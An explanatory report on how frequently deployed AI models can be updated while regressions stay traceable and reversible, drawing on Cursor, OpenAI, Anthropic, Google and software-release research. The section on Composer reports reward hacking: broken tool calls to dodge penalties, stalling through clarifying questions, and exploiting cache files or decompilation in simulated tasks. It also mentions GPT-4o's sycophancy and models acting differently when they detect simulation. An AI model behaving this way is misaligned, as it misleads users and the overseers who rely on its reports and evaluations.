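# How Often Deployed AI Models Can Be Updated While Behavior Changes Stay Traceable and Reversible

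## What gets updated, and what attribution and rollback require

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, keep changing after their release. The companies that run them retrain them, rewrite their standing instructions and move them to new hardware, usually while people are using them. Many of these changes are feedback-driven updates, in which the company trains the new version on users' reactions or chooses it because of them. Sometimes an update makes a model worse, and the company has to work out which change was responsible and reverse it. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, as its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) recounts. Tracing and reversing a change are both difficult, partly because a deployed model has many parts.

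### What a deployed model consists of

The core of a deployed AI system is the model's weights, billions of numbers that are set during training and together determine which word the model is likely to produce next. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point in training. The answer a user sees also depends on several other parts of the system, and a company can change any of them without training the model.

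One of them is the system prompt, standing instructions that the company places before the user's message. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list a January 2026 change to the system prompt that gave GPT-5.2 Instant a more conversational default personality. A short addition to the prompt can also make a model perform worse. In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, added an instruction to its coding tool, Claude Code, to keep final responses to 100 words or fewer unless the task needed more detail. Weeks of internal testing had shown no problem, but according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, two Claude models then did 3% worse on one test in a broader set. The company removed the instruction four days after shipping it.

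Reasoning effort is a setting for how long a model works through a problem before it answers. More effort generally gives better answers but longer waits. Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default from high to medium in March 2026 because some users waited so long that the program looked frozen. It reversed this about a month later, when users said they preferred the better answers. OpenAI changed such a setting by accident in January 2026. While shortening two of the thinking times for GPT-5.2 Thinking, it also shortened a third, called Extended, and took 25 days to restore it.

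Many products also keep a memory of a user's earlier conversations and feed parts of it back to the model, so two people can get different answers to the same question from the same weights. OpenAI has seen memory make flattery worse in some cases, but has no evidence that it does so broadly.

A router may decide which model handles a request. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, its router sent easy questions to a fast model and hard ones to a slower reasoning model. OpenAI continuously trained that router on signals such as how often users switched models by hand and which responses they preferred, so a feedback-driven update could change what users saw without changing either model. OpenAI has since cut back on automatic switching. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reported that OpenAI removed it in December 2025 for free users and for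 subscribers to Go, a low-priced plan. On the Plus and Pro plans, the fastest setting no longer switches to more thinking automatically, though OpenAI can still switch models for safety. Reaching a usage limit may also switch a user to a different model, as OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* explains.

The router is part of the serving stack, the hardware and software that run a model and carry requests to it. Faults in this stack can look just like a worse model. InfoQ (2025) reported that three separate infrastructure bugs intermittently degraded answers from Claude, which Anthropic runs on three hardware platforms, in August and early September 2025. Heavy demand did not cause any of the bugs, and the complaints looked like ordinary variation at first.

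### Names that stay still and names that move

Providers offer outside developers two kinds of model name: snapshots and aliases. A snapshot is a dated version that the provider says it will keep unchanged, so claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 should always lead to the same weights. An alias is a name that the provider can point at a new version. Google, for example, swaps the model behind its "latest" names at each new release, with two weeks' notice by email.

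A model's name does not always show whether it is an alias or a fixed snapshot. For example, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias, while claude-sonnet-4-6, which also has no date, is a fixed snapshot. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* corrects this as a common confusion. An alias also does not always point to the newest model. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that gpt-5.6 routes to gpt-5.6-sol, one of three models released together.

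Even a snapshot does not fix everything that affects a model's behavior. Anthropic promises not to change the weights or configuration behind an existing name, but the router, the safety classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and answers) and the logic that picks each word can all change. It tells developers who notice an unexpected difference that an infrastructure update is the most likely cause. Behavioral drift, a change over time in how a model served under one name behaves, can therefore occur even when the weights stay fixed.

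### One feedback-driven update, step by step

An update of this kind starts with collecting users' reactions. In ChatGPT these include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, can learn from whether programmers accept the completions its Tab model suggests. For Composer, Cursor's model for larger coding jobs, each round begins with billions of tokens (words and fragments of words) from users' sessions with the current version, according to *Improving Composer through real-time RL* by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues.

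Next the company turns the reactions into a reward signal, a score that training is meant to raise. This signal rarely depends on user approval alone. OpenAI also scores whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with its published rules for model behavior. The weight given to each score matters as much as which scores are included. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one answer scores 0.9 for correctness and 0.4 for user approval, and another scores 0.7 and 0.8. If correctness counts for 80% of the total, the first answer wins by 0.80 to 0.72. If the two scores count equally, the second wins by 0.75 to 0.65. Changing the weights can therefore push the model toward the answer people like better, even if the standard for correctness stays the same.

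Training uses reinforcement learning, a loop in which the model writes responses to prompts, the reward signal scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. It works best "on-policy", when the responses come from the same version of the model that the algorithm is adjusting. Data from an older version makes training harder and, Jackson and colleagues warn, raises the chance of pushing a behavior past the point where it helps. This gives Cursor a reason to update the model quickly.

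Developers then test the new version. Some tests are fixed sets of questions on subjects such as math and coding; in others, experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it behaves. A release gate is a set of tests that a version must pass before it reaches users. Cursor, for example, deploys a new Composer checkpoint only if its test suites show no significant regressions. Not every test is a gate. In spring 2025, OpenAI could stop a launch over a failed safety evaluation, but it used its measurements of hallucination and deception mostly to track progress.

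A version that passes usually goes to a small group first, through a canary release or an A/B test. In a canary release, the company gives the new version to a small share of users and watches for problems. For example, it might send 1% of requests to the new version for a day and stop if errors rise. In an A/B test, the company gives two versions to randomly chosen groups and compares the results, but only on the measures it has chosen. Cursor found in such a test that an improved Composer 1.5 drew 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

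Full release comes last, and the reactions to it can inform the next round. The update cadence is the time between one release and the next. For Composer, the whole process takes about five hours. For Tab, Cursor reported needing 1.5 to 2 hours to roll out a checkpoint and gather the data for the next training step. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year, or roughly one every ten weeks.

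### Finding the cause and going back

A regression is behavior that got worse after a change, whether or not anyone meant the change to affect it. In spring 2026, for example, Claude Code became forgetful and repetitive after Anthropic changed how it stored old reasoning so that idle sessions would be quicker and cheaper to resume. Attribution means showing which change, or combination of changes, caused a difference in behavior. Anthropic did this when it traced a month of complaints about Claude Code to three separate changes, including the one that introduced the storage bug. Rollback means returning users to an earlier version after a release goes wrong. OpenAI did this in June 2025, when it withdrew a snapshot of o4-mini less than a week after deploying it.

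Rollback does not always have to wait for attribution. OpenAI rolled back o4-mini because its automated monitoring had detected a rise in content flags, which was reason enough whatever the cause. But a company that rolls back without knowing the cause loses the update's improvements along with its faults, and may well reintroduce the same fault in the next update. If several releases have gone out since the problem began, the company also has to know how far back to go.

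Software engineers have two standard ways to find out which change caused a behavior. Ablation removes one change at a time to see what effect it had. Anthropic did this when it deleted lines from Claude Code's system prompt one by one and reran its tests. Bisection tests the midpoint of a series of changes and halves the range each time. If a team released a new version every five hours, it would produce 33 versions in a week, and bisection would find the faulty one in at most six tests. This assumes that a single version introduced the fault, that the fault stayed in every later version, and that each test result was a reliable yes or no.

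Those conditions often hold for ordinary code, and the search ends at code that a programmer can read. The storage bug in Claude Code cleared the model's earlier reasoning on every turn instead of once. A programmer who sees that line can see why the tool became forgetful, though finding and confirming the bug still took Anthropic over a week. This kind of search works less well on a trained model.

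To begin with, its answers vary from run to run, and much of the variation is deliberate. A model gives every possible next token a score, and the software converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, give the usual formula. The probability of token i is

P(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where zᵢ is the token's score and T is the "temperature", a setting that controls how adventurous the choice is. If only two tokens are in play, with scores of 2 and 1, the model picks the favorite 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% at 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, the favorite always wins.

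Models often give different answers to the same question even at a temperature of zero, which should in principle produce the same answer every time. The Decoder's *Thinking Machines wants large language models to give consistent answers every time* shows a DeepSeek model doing this. The main reason is that a server handles many people's requests together, in batches whose size depends on how busy it is. Batch size can affect the order in which the chips add numbers, and because computers round as they go, a different order can give a slightly different total. When two tokens are almost tied, that difference is enough to change which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer then follows from a different word. Successive requests may also run on different hardware. Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to GPT-4.1 over two weeks and saw the token probabilities fluctuate around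 their averages throughout.

Engineers can remove the batch effect. Willison (2025) pointed to code from the AI company Thinking Machines that makes a small open model, Qwen3-8B, give repeatable results. But answers still vary because of deliberate sampling and differences in what users ask, so one bad answer is very weak evidence of a regression. A company has to compare the rate of bad answers before and after a change, which can take a large sample.

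A second difficulty is that training typically alters all the weights at once. Chauvin and colleagues trained five small open models a little further on ordinary chat conversations and found that a single step on a single example could measurably shift the probabilities of what the models would output after the unrelated letter "x". A shift that small may never matter to a user, but it means nobody can assume that an update affected only the subject it was about.

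A trained model also has no line that someone could read as the cause of a behavior change. Comparing two checkpoints yields billions of small numerical differences, none labeled with its effect. Ablation is still possible, but it means retraining the model without one ingredient, which costs far more than deleting a sentence from a prompt. It can also mislead when an update contains several changes. OpenAI, for example, tests many minor adjustments separately and then combines them into one update. If either of two adjustments would produce a fault by itself, removing each in turn leaves the fault in place, which wrongly suggests that neither causes it.

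In *LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) say developers should decide whether to release each update based on its risk of regression, prepare a rollback beforehand, and log what changed, when, why, who approved it and how it affected downstream behavior. For a system like ChatGPT, the log would need to cover prompts, settings, routers and serving software as well as weights, and the company would have to keep the old version of each. Jiang and colleagues examined more than 20 industry-specific models and concluded that developers rarely package such practices into a reusable workflow.

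### The time between updates

How often a company can safely update a model depends on how long it needs to notice a regression, find its cause and reverse it. The storage bug in Claude Code lasted 15 days, from March 26 to April 10, 2026. If a fault in a model's weights lasted that long while the company released a new checkpoint every five hours, 72 checkpoints would follow the faulty one. Each would be trained on top of it, and many would be trained on users' reactions to it. Waiting longer between releases also causes problems, because users live longer with faults the company already knows how to fix, and a release that combines ten weeks of changes leaves investigators with more possible causes to check when something goes wrong.

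Cursor trains its model in small steps and releases the result several times a day, so that each step can use reactions to the version it is about to change. Other developers prefer dated releases that stay fixed once they have passed a full set of tests, so that everyone knows which version they are using and when it changed. Developers can also leave the weights alone and store what the system learns in memories, prompts and documents that people can read, edit and delete.

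## The case for small updates, many times a day

Cursor's practice of releasing a new model every few hours follows an old argument in software engineering. If something breaks after a release with one change, engineers have only that change to investigate, whereas a release with 40 changes leaves them 40 to investigate, plus 780 pairs that might be harmless separately but harmful together. OpenAI's combined updates carry some of this risk.

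Frequent releases can also bring fixes sooner. A fix held for the next scheduled release waits, on average, half the time between releases. That is five weeks if a company releases every ten weeks, and two and a half hours if it releases every five hours. A team that releases several times a day has to automate its testing and deployment, so it gets constant practice with the tools it will need to reverse an update.

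User feedback also goes out of date. If a company collects ratings for ten weeks before training on them, many will be about faults it has already fixed. A company that updates within hours avoids this and sees people's responses to each change the same day.

### What surveys of software teams found

The best-known evidence on release frequency comes from a yearly survey of people who build and run software. DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2024) is the tenth report from DevOps Research and Assessment, a group that is now part of Google Cloud. The survey asks how often a team deploys changes, how long a change takes to reach users, what share of deployments fail and need a quick repair or a rollback, and how long recovery takes. A statistical method called cluster analysis then sorts similar answers into groups. In 2024 it produced four:

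| Group | Share of respondents | Deployment frequency | Failed changes | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite | 19% | Several times a day | 5% | Under an hour |
| High | 22% | Daily to weekly | 20% | Under a day |
| Medium | 35% | Weekly to monthly | 10% | Under a day |
| Low | 25% | Monthly to every six months | 40% | A week to a month |

The top and bottom rows fit the argument for frequent releases very well, but the middle rows do not. The "high" group deploys more often than the "medium" group, and its deployments fail twice as often. DORA ranked the faster group higher, but conceded that there may be no universal answer to whether it is better to deploy more often or fail less often.

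The failure rate per change also doesn't measure how often users run into trouble. An elite team that deploys five times a day with a 5% failure rate has a failure about every four days. A medium team that deploys every two weeks has one about every 20 weeks. The elite team's advantage is that it recovers from each failure within an hour. Cursor's pace for Composer is close to five releases a day, so at the same 5% failure rate it would ship a bad checkpoint about every four days. That may be acceptable if the company notices and recovers within an hour, but much less so if it takes two weeks.

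The following year's report, DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), calls the trade-off between speed and stability a myth. It surveyed nearly 5,000 people, about 16% of whom worked in organizations that deployed several times a day. Two of its seven groups, with 20% of respondents each, were both fast and stable. But some slower teams were stable too. Another 15% of respondents belonged to a group that DORA labels "stable and methodical", which released more slowly than most and had reliable systems, good products and little burnout.

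None of this shows that releasing more often makes software more stable. Excellent automated tests let a team release often and also reduce failures, so the tests may explain both. RedMonk (2025), an analyst firm, complains that many organizations have turned DORA's descriptions of patterns into a scorecard. In a foreword to DORA's 2025 report, Gene Kim, who worked on the early surveys, lists requirements for frequent deployment, including automated tests, close monitoring and an architecture that lets teams change and deploy their own parts independently. A trained model lacks such an architecture, because the same weights handle every task and even a tiny training step can shift answers on unrelated subjects.

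The evidence for small changes is somewhat more direct. DORA reports that larger changes have consistently been slower and more likely to cause instability. It used this to explain a surprising result in the 2024 survey, where a 25% increase in AI use was associated with an estimated 7.2% fall in software delivery stability. AI lets programmers write more code in the same time, so their changes may have grown. This is only a hypothesis, but AI use was again associated with more instability in the 2025 survey, even though it was now also associated with faster delivery.

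DORA's surveys cover changes to code and configuration, so they apply fairly well to a system prompt or a reasoning-effort setting, which a company can edit and restore like any other configuration. They do not measure updates to trained weights. They also count only failures that somebody noticed and had to repair quickly, so they might miss a model that has become slightly more flattering.

### What happened when Firefox and Facebook sped up

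Firefox is a closer comparison because one organization changed its own schedule. In March 2011 Mozilla, which makes the browser, moved from major releases about a year apart to one every six weeks. *Understanding the impact of rapid releases on software quality* (Khomh, Adams and colleagues, 2014) compared crash reports and bug records from 2010 and 2011 and found no significant difference between the two schedules in the number of crash-related bugs that users reported per day after a release. Under the six-week schedule, developers fixed those bugs in a median of 6 days instead of 16.

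However, Mozilla fixed a smaller share of reported bugs on the new schedule. Almost every version from the old schedule had at least half of its reported bugs fixed, and no version from the new one did. A Mozilla engineer told Khomh and colleagues that the harder bugs now moved to later releases, which may also partly explain why the median fix looked so quick. When Firefox crashed, it typically did so after about 6 minutes of use on the new schedule and 11 on the old. Another engineer thought this had more to do with big changes in Firefox 4, the last version on the old schedule, than with the new schedule. Individual code changes also touched more files than before, so releasing more often did not make each change smaller.

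Rapid release also didn't get finished fixes to users sooner. In *The Impact of Rapid Release Cycles on the Integration Delay*, da Costa, McIntosh and colleagues (2017) studied 72,114 Firefox bug fixes and improvements, and found that completed work took a median of 57 days longer to reach users under rapid release. One reason is that Mozilla had always put out minor releases between the major ones. Counting both kinds, the median interval was 40 days on the old schedule and 42 on the new, so releases came about as often as before. The new schedule also put each version through three testing channels for six weeks each, so although a new version came out every six weeks, its code was at least 18 weeks old when it reached the general public.

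Frequent releases therefore don't guarantee that fixes reach users quickly. Cursor avoids Firefox's delay because its five-hour cycle runs from a user's reaction to the release of a new model. But Firefox spent much of that delay testing each version in a series of channels, each with roughly ten times as many users as the one before. Cursor could release about 200 checkpoints in the six weeks that one Firefox version spent in a single channel.

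Facebook's experience was more encouraging. Rossi, Shibley and colleagues (2016), several of whom worked at the company, examined seven years of data on its mobile apps. Over four of those years, the Android app went from a release every eight weeks to one every week, with no direct effect on software quality or programmers' productivity. They credit automation, which the faster schedule forced the company to improve. This supports the idea that frequent releases make a team better at releasing, at least for programs written by hand.

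### From weekly retraining to hourly feedback

Frequent retraining on human feedback was an established research method before Cursor used it in a product. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, describes retraining models roughly every week. Crowdworkers chatted with a recent version and chose the better of two responses. The researchers used these choices to train a preference model, which predicts the responses people will like, and then trained the assistant to score well with it. Crowdworkers then chatted with the new assistant, and the researchers used their comparisons in the next round of training. The crowdworkers were paid to evaluate the model, so a bad version did not disrupt anyone's ordinary work.

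Cursor applied a much faster loop to paying customers, beginning with Tab, its small completion model. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025), written by developers of reinforcement learning software, describes Tab as the first successful case of improving a live service in this way. According to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, the model handles more than 400 million requests a day. Their simplified version of its reward gives 0.75 for a suggestion the programmer accepts, −0.25 for one the programmer rejects, and 0 when Tab suggests nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

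0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so training pushes the model to stay silent when a suggestion is less likely than that to be accepted. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the total number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The gain was almost entirely in fewer unwanted suggestions, which was the aim.

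### Why the data has to be fresh

The reason for updating Tab so quickly lies in the mathematics of the training method, called a policy gradient. The "policy" is the model, considered as a set of probabilities for what it will do in each situation. The standard formula for improving it is

∇J = E[R(s, a) · ∇ log π(a | s)]

Here J is the average reward, s is the situation (such as the code on the programmer's screen), a is the model's action, R is the reward, and π(a | s) is the probability the model gave that action. The symbol ∇ is the direction in which to adjust the weights. Each action contributes an adjustment that makes it more or less likely to be repeated, depending on its reward, and the formula averages these adjustments.

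The average is correct only if the actions come from the current model. Suppose an old version made a risky suggestion in half of all cases and the current version makes it in 5%. Data from the old version contains ten times too many of those suggestions. Engineers can give old examples less weight, but this correction becomes noisy when the two versions differ a lot, and it can't supply reactions to something the old version never did. The surest way to get the right data is to deploy the new model and observe the results.

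How fresh the data must be is a matter of degree. SemiAnalysis notes that classic policy-gradient methods assume a single set of weights, which forces the system to stop and wait between steps. Cursor relaxes this assumption when it trains Composer in simulated coding environments. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which provides infrastructure for that training, explains in Sequoia Capital's podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the data may come from slightly older weights. This might lower training quality by a few percent, but it keeps expensive chips busy. A company can therefore weigh the harm from stale data against other drawbacks, and there is no mathematical requirement to update every five hours or at any other interval.

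### Real-time training of Composer

In March 2026 Jackson and colleagues announced that Cursor was using the same approach for Composer. The approach is attractive mainly because simulated training leaves out the user. A programmer's computer is fairly easy to imitate, but the programmer who directs the work and judges the result is much harder to imitate. Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead for Composer 2, also told Sequoia Capital that a model can sometimes tell when its environment is simulated and behaves differently when it does. Tests in a simulated environment may therefore not show how the model will behave for customers.

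Software in the editor records what users do after Composer responds, usually within an hour, and Cursor uses these reactions in its five-hour cycle of training and testing. Users get each new checkpoint through Auto, the setting in which Cursor chooses the model for them.

Training on real use is less efficient than training in simulation. In simulation, Cursor can have the model try the same task 16 or even 128 times and compare the attempts. A real user provides one attempt, and may be unhappy for reasons unrelated to the model. Each update therefore needs a very large batch of sessions to get a reliable signal. Cassano describes the steps as very large, and the chips sit idle while the data comes in. The model also has to be good before the process starts, since people will not use a bad one long enough for it to learn from them. These updates are small in the sense that little time separates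 them, but each one uses a lot of data and can change every weight.

The A/B testing that found fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages also found that Composer 1.5's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often and that responses arrived 10.3% faster. Jackson and colleagues do not report sample sizes, margins of error, or how many checkpoints separated the versions they compared. So the results suggest that the process as a whole helped, but they cannot show that a typical five-hour update was an improvement.

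The share of edits that users keep could also rise because the model avoids hard tasks. In an invented example, 80 of 100 tasks are easy and 20 are hard, and users keep 90% of the edits on easy tasks and 40% on hard ones. If the model attempts every task, users keep 80 of 100 edits. If it skips the hard ones, they keep 72 of 80, so the rate rises from 80% to 90% while users get eight fewer useful edits. Composer did learn to avoid risky edits at one point.

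### Two ways Composer gamed its reward

Reward hacking is the term for raising the reward without doing what the reward was supposed to encourage. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases.

The first involved tool calls, the commands that Composer issues to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to issue a broken call when it was likely to fail at a task, and never received a negative reward for it. This can happen even though the model doesn't learn directly from discarded examples. Training made ordinary failed attempts less likely. Because the probabilities of all possible responses add up to one, other responses had to become more likely, and these could include broken calls, which carried no penalty. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping these examples and counting them as failures. Jackson and colleagues do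 not say how the company noticed it.

In the second case, Composer began putting off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it could not lose points for code it had not written. Cursor does want the model to ask when a request is ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward kept encouraging more questions no matter how many the model already asked. Without a fix, the share of responses containing edits would have dropped steeply. Cursor caught the problem through monitoring and changed the reward, which stabilized the editing rate.

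Jackson and colleagues argue that real-time training makes reward hacking more likely but also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users want their work done and will not be satisfied by a trick. If the reward captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model, so each hack reveals a flaw in the training system.

The claim is somewhat convincing for programming, where bad code tends to fail and users tend to delete it. But it assumes that the reward captures what users want, and in both of Cursor's cases it did not. The model wasn't penalized for broken calls because Cursor was discarding the evidence of them. Cursor noticed the clarifying questions because it was tracking how often the model made edits, and a company that tracked only the reward could have missed them. An exploit that users enjoy would be even harder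 to catch this way, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o's flattery.

Monitoring can catch exploits in simulation too. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes an exercise in which the model had to rebuild a deleted feature. The model found a leftover cache file and used it to work out part of the deleted code. In another case it decompiled a program to reconstruct the missing piece. Cursor found both exploits with automated monitoring tools, and no customer was affected, whereas customers receive the broken tool calls when an exploit emerges in real-time training.

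This account also comes from the company that sells Composer. Cursor deserves credit for publishing two embarrassing failures, but it chose which ones to publish, and both ended in a fix. The account cannot include exploits that nobody has noticed.

The second exploit also exposes a weakness in the argument about suspects. The fault was in the reward, which every checkpoint shared, so there may have been no single bad release to find. Suppose each new checkpoint made 1% fewer edits than the one before. A test comparing each checkpoint with its predecessor might pass them all, but after a week and 33 releases the model would make 28% fewer edits. Also comparing each checkpoint with a fixed older version would reveal the decline, though a team that checks this often will also get false alarms. In both cases, Cursor corrected the reward and kept training. Its posts on Tab and Composer do not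 describe tracing a fault to a particular checkpoint or returning users to an earlier one.

Updating every five hours may not remain practical either. As coding models take on longer jobs, users may check the results only every few hours. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer, because people will be judging finished work. A single judgment of a long job also makes it hard to tell which step went wrong. Cassano told Sequoia Capital that Cursor was shortening the interval between updates while it worked out the right training settings, but would eventually have to lengthen it again.

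## The case for dated releases behind a full set of tests

A longer interval between updates leaves time for slower tests. A company can run automated question sets in an afternoon, but specialists who try to provoke dangerous behavior from a model may need days, and outside evaluators may need weeks. If a full evaluation took two weeks, a company that released a checkpoint every five hours and fully evaluated each one would have about 67 evaluations running at once. It would more likely run only the quick tests, and users would be the first to encounter faults that take longer to find. People who favor dated releases would rather have fewer versions and test each one thoroughly.

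A fixed version also lets different people test the same model. If a user complains in June about an answer from May, an engineer can ask the same model the same question a few hundred times and measure how often it goes wrong. Researchers can repeat a published experiment, and a regulator can confirm that the model on sale is the one the company tested. In *Feature Request*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, researchers asked for a dated snapshot of the GPT-5 chat model so that its behavior would not change after they published results about it. Developers could access that model through the alias gpt-5-chat-latest, which OpenAI shut down in July 2026, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*.

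Rare faults are easier to study when each version stays deployed longer. If a fault occurs once in a million conversations and a product has two million conversations a day, a version deployed for five hours will probably never show it, while one deployed for ten weeks will show it about 140 times. Successive checkpoints probably share many faults, so a company that updates quickly could pool reports from several checkpoints, but it would have to guess which ones to include.

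An older dated version can also stay available alongside its replacement. OpenAI advises developers to send typical requests to both models and compare the answers, speed and cost before switching. Running both in the same week makes it less likely that a difference comes from a change in what users are asking.

Thorough testing doesn't catch every fault. For example, an OpenAI update to GPT-4o passed its tests but flattered users. But when releases are infrequent, a company that discovers such a fault has few versions to check and a well-tested one to return to.

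### What providers promise to keep fixed

Developers benefit from a fixed version only if the provider leaves it unchanged and keeps it available. Anthropic promises not to change the weights or configuration behind a fixed name, though it may change the software around the model. Google is less definite about its stable models, which it says "usually don't change". In older documentation, OpenAI recommended pinned versions as the best way to get consistent behavior. It also warned that the same prompt might work differently in the next snapshot, and counted such differences as backward-compatible even though they could break a developer's product.

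Aliases come with weaker guarantees than dated releases, and one alias can refer to different models at the same time. In Claude Code, Anthropic points the name "opus" to Opus 5.5 for customers on Google Cloud and to Opus 4.6 for those on Microsoft Foundry. Two programmers who report a problem with "opus" may therefore be using different models.

Developers have also lost a way to make their tests less noisy. The October 2026 version of Anthropic's API rejects any request that sets the temperature, and Google deprecated the same setting in July. A developer who can't reduce the randomness needs more test runs to tell whether a different answer comes from a change in the model or from chance.

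Every provider eventually retires its fixed versions. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for general models, three months for specialized variants, and perhaps as little as two weeks for previews, unless safety or compliance requires it to move faster. It gave six months' notice for GPT-5. But in October 2026 it announced that GPT-4.1 and the remaining dated versions of GPT-4o would shut down in three months, without explaining the shorter period. OpenAI can also change its recommended replacement during the notice period. In mid-2026 it recommended that GPT-5 customers move to gpt-5.6-sol, then later changed this to gpt-6.1-sol. A developer who began testing promptly may have tested a model that OpenAI no longer recommended by the deadline.

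In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises 60 days' notice before it retires a model, and Claude Opus 4.5 is getting exactly that. An earlier version set a general minimum of six months. The dated snapshot claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 stopped working on November 30, 2026, 14 months after the date in its name. Anthropic does tell developers how long they can count on a model. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, will stay available until at least November 2027.

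Google has replaced some models much sooner. It released Gemini 3.7 Flash as a production model on August 13, 2026, at an introductory price that was to last until the end of the year. On October 8 it deprecated the model and began sending requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash, with no earlier notice in its changelog. The model had lasted eight weeks, less than the average time between OpenAI's major updates to GPT-4o. Google did something similar with Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which collects Google's announcements. In September Google said it would serve the 2.5 models until further notice, but in November it gave 29 days' warning that requests for 2.5 Pro would go to Gemini 3.8 Flash.

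| Provider | Stated minimum notice | Recent example | Requests after retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Opus 4.5: 60 days | Fail |
| OpenAI | 6 months for general models, 3 for variants | GPT-5: 6 months; GPT-4.1: 3 months | Fail |
| Google (Gemini API) | 2 weeks for previews | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 29 days | Often go to another model |

The last column matters for attribution. A failed request stops the product, but the developer learns at once that the model has gone. Automatic routing keeps the product running but puts a different model behind the old name, so a developer who missed the announcement may spend days looking in their own code for the cause of a change in behavior. Google's practice has varied. In documentation from earlier in 2026, Google Cloud told customers that requests for a retired model would typically return an error.

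Providers retire models largely because keeping them available is expensive. Anthropic says the cost and complexity of doing so rise roughly in proportion to the number of models. It has committed to preserving the weights of every model it has publicly released, and hopes to make past models available again one day. Until then, Anthropic can use the preserved weights to investigate a retired model, but customers can't return to it.

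### Testing a new version before adopting it

Even a provider that tests carefully can't test every product that other companies have built on its model. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 test questions correctly, and its successor answers 850 correctly. The successor may have fixed 100 wrong answers and broken 50 right ones. A company whose product depends on those 50 gets a worse model, although the overall score went up. Researchers call these new errors negative flips.

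In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) propose that companies using a model ("deployers") run their own release gate. A deployer begins with a "production contract", a list of measurable requirements for its product. It then groups its test prompts by what could go wrong, runs each prompt several times, and records the model's name, the prompt and the time. It compares each group's results with the contract. If any group falls short, the deployer holds back the new version while it changes its prompts, revises its workflow or switches to a fallback, and then tests again.

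Their example is an assistant that writes code for databases and servers. The contract might require more than 95% of its database code to pass the tests, all of its output in JSON (a standard data format) to be valid, and none of its code to contain a security violation. Scoring the groups separately keeps a large improvement in database code from hiding a new formatting fault.

Chishti and colleagues tried the method on seven Claude models, running each of 25 prompts three to five times. The models' database and login code stayed fairly stable, but their structured data did not. Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in information nobody had asked for, and Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript instead of Python. Both faults could break a program that expected a particular format, even if a human reader would hardly mind.

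The trial shows that the method can find differences that matter to a product, but gives little evidence of how often updates cause them. Chishti and colleagues used Claude's web chat, where they couldn't fix an exact version or control its settings. They sometimes compared small models with large ones rather than a model with its successor. They saw one of Sonnet 4's database functions pass every test and then fail one the next day, which they took as a sign of a silent infrastructure change. It could equally have been chance, since other prompts in the trial passed on one run and failed on the next.

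Five runs are also too few for a strict requirement. A model that breaks the format one time in five will pass five runs in a row about a third of the time. A tester needs 299 runs without a failure to be 95% confident that a fault occurs less than 1% of the time. Testing 25 prompts this way takes nearly 7,500 runs each time the model changes.

This is one form of the objection that full evaluations cost too much to repeat often, which Chishti and colleagues list among their unsolved problems. A deployer can reduce the cost by running the long tests only on the groups where a failure would do real damage, and by checking formats with ordinary software. The cost also supports dated releases, because a deployer can afford 7,500 runs twice a year far more easily than five times a day.

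However, a deployer's gate is weaker than the provider's. It can block a new version only while the old one remains available. When Anthropic retires a model, a deployer whose tests have failed has 60 days to fix its prompts or find another model. If the provider moves an alias or changes its serving software, the new behavior may reach users before the deployer has tested it.

### Keeping a record of each release

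The change logs and rollback plans that Jiang and colleagues recommend are part of a release cycle for companies that train their own models. The cycle starts when monitoring turns up a reason to update, such as an incident or a change in what users need. The developers then plan the update and decide which regressions would be unacceptable. Setting these limits before training makes it harder to excuse a bad result on the grounds that the rest of the update looks good. After training, the developers run the same evaluations on the old and new versions and compare their abilities, safety and running costs. If the results are acceptable, they release the new version in stages.

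Each release also needs an evidence package containing the test results, the monitoring signals that prompted the update, and any regressions with their diagnosed causes. The change log lists changes to the training data and objectives, any changes that affect safety, and the expected effects. Jiang and colleagues also want developers to share summaries with outsiders and learn from incidents.

No one has yet shown that this cycle reduces regressions. Jiang and colleagues scored industrial models on their other four principles but left out this one because they considered its practices already clearer. So their survey can't show how many developers keep such records, or whether those who do have fewer failures.

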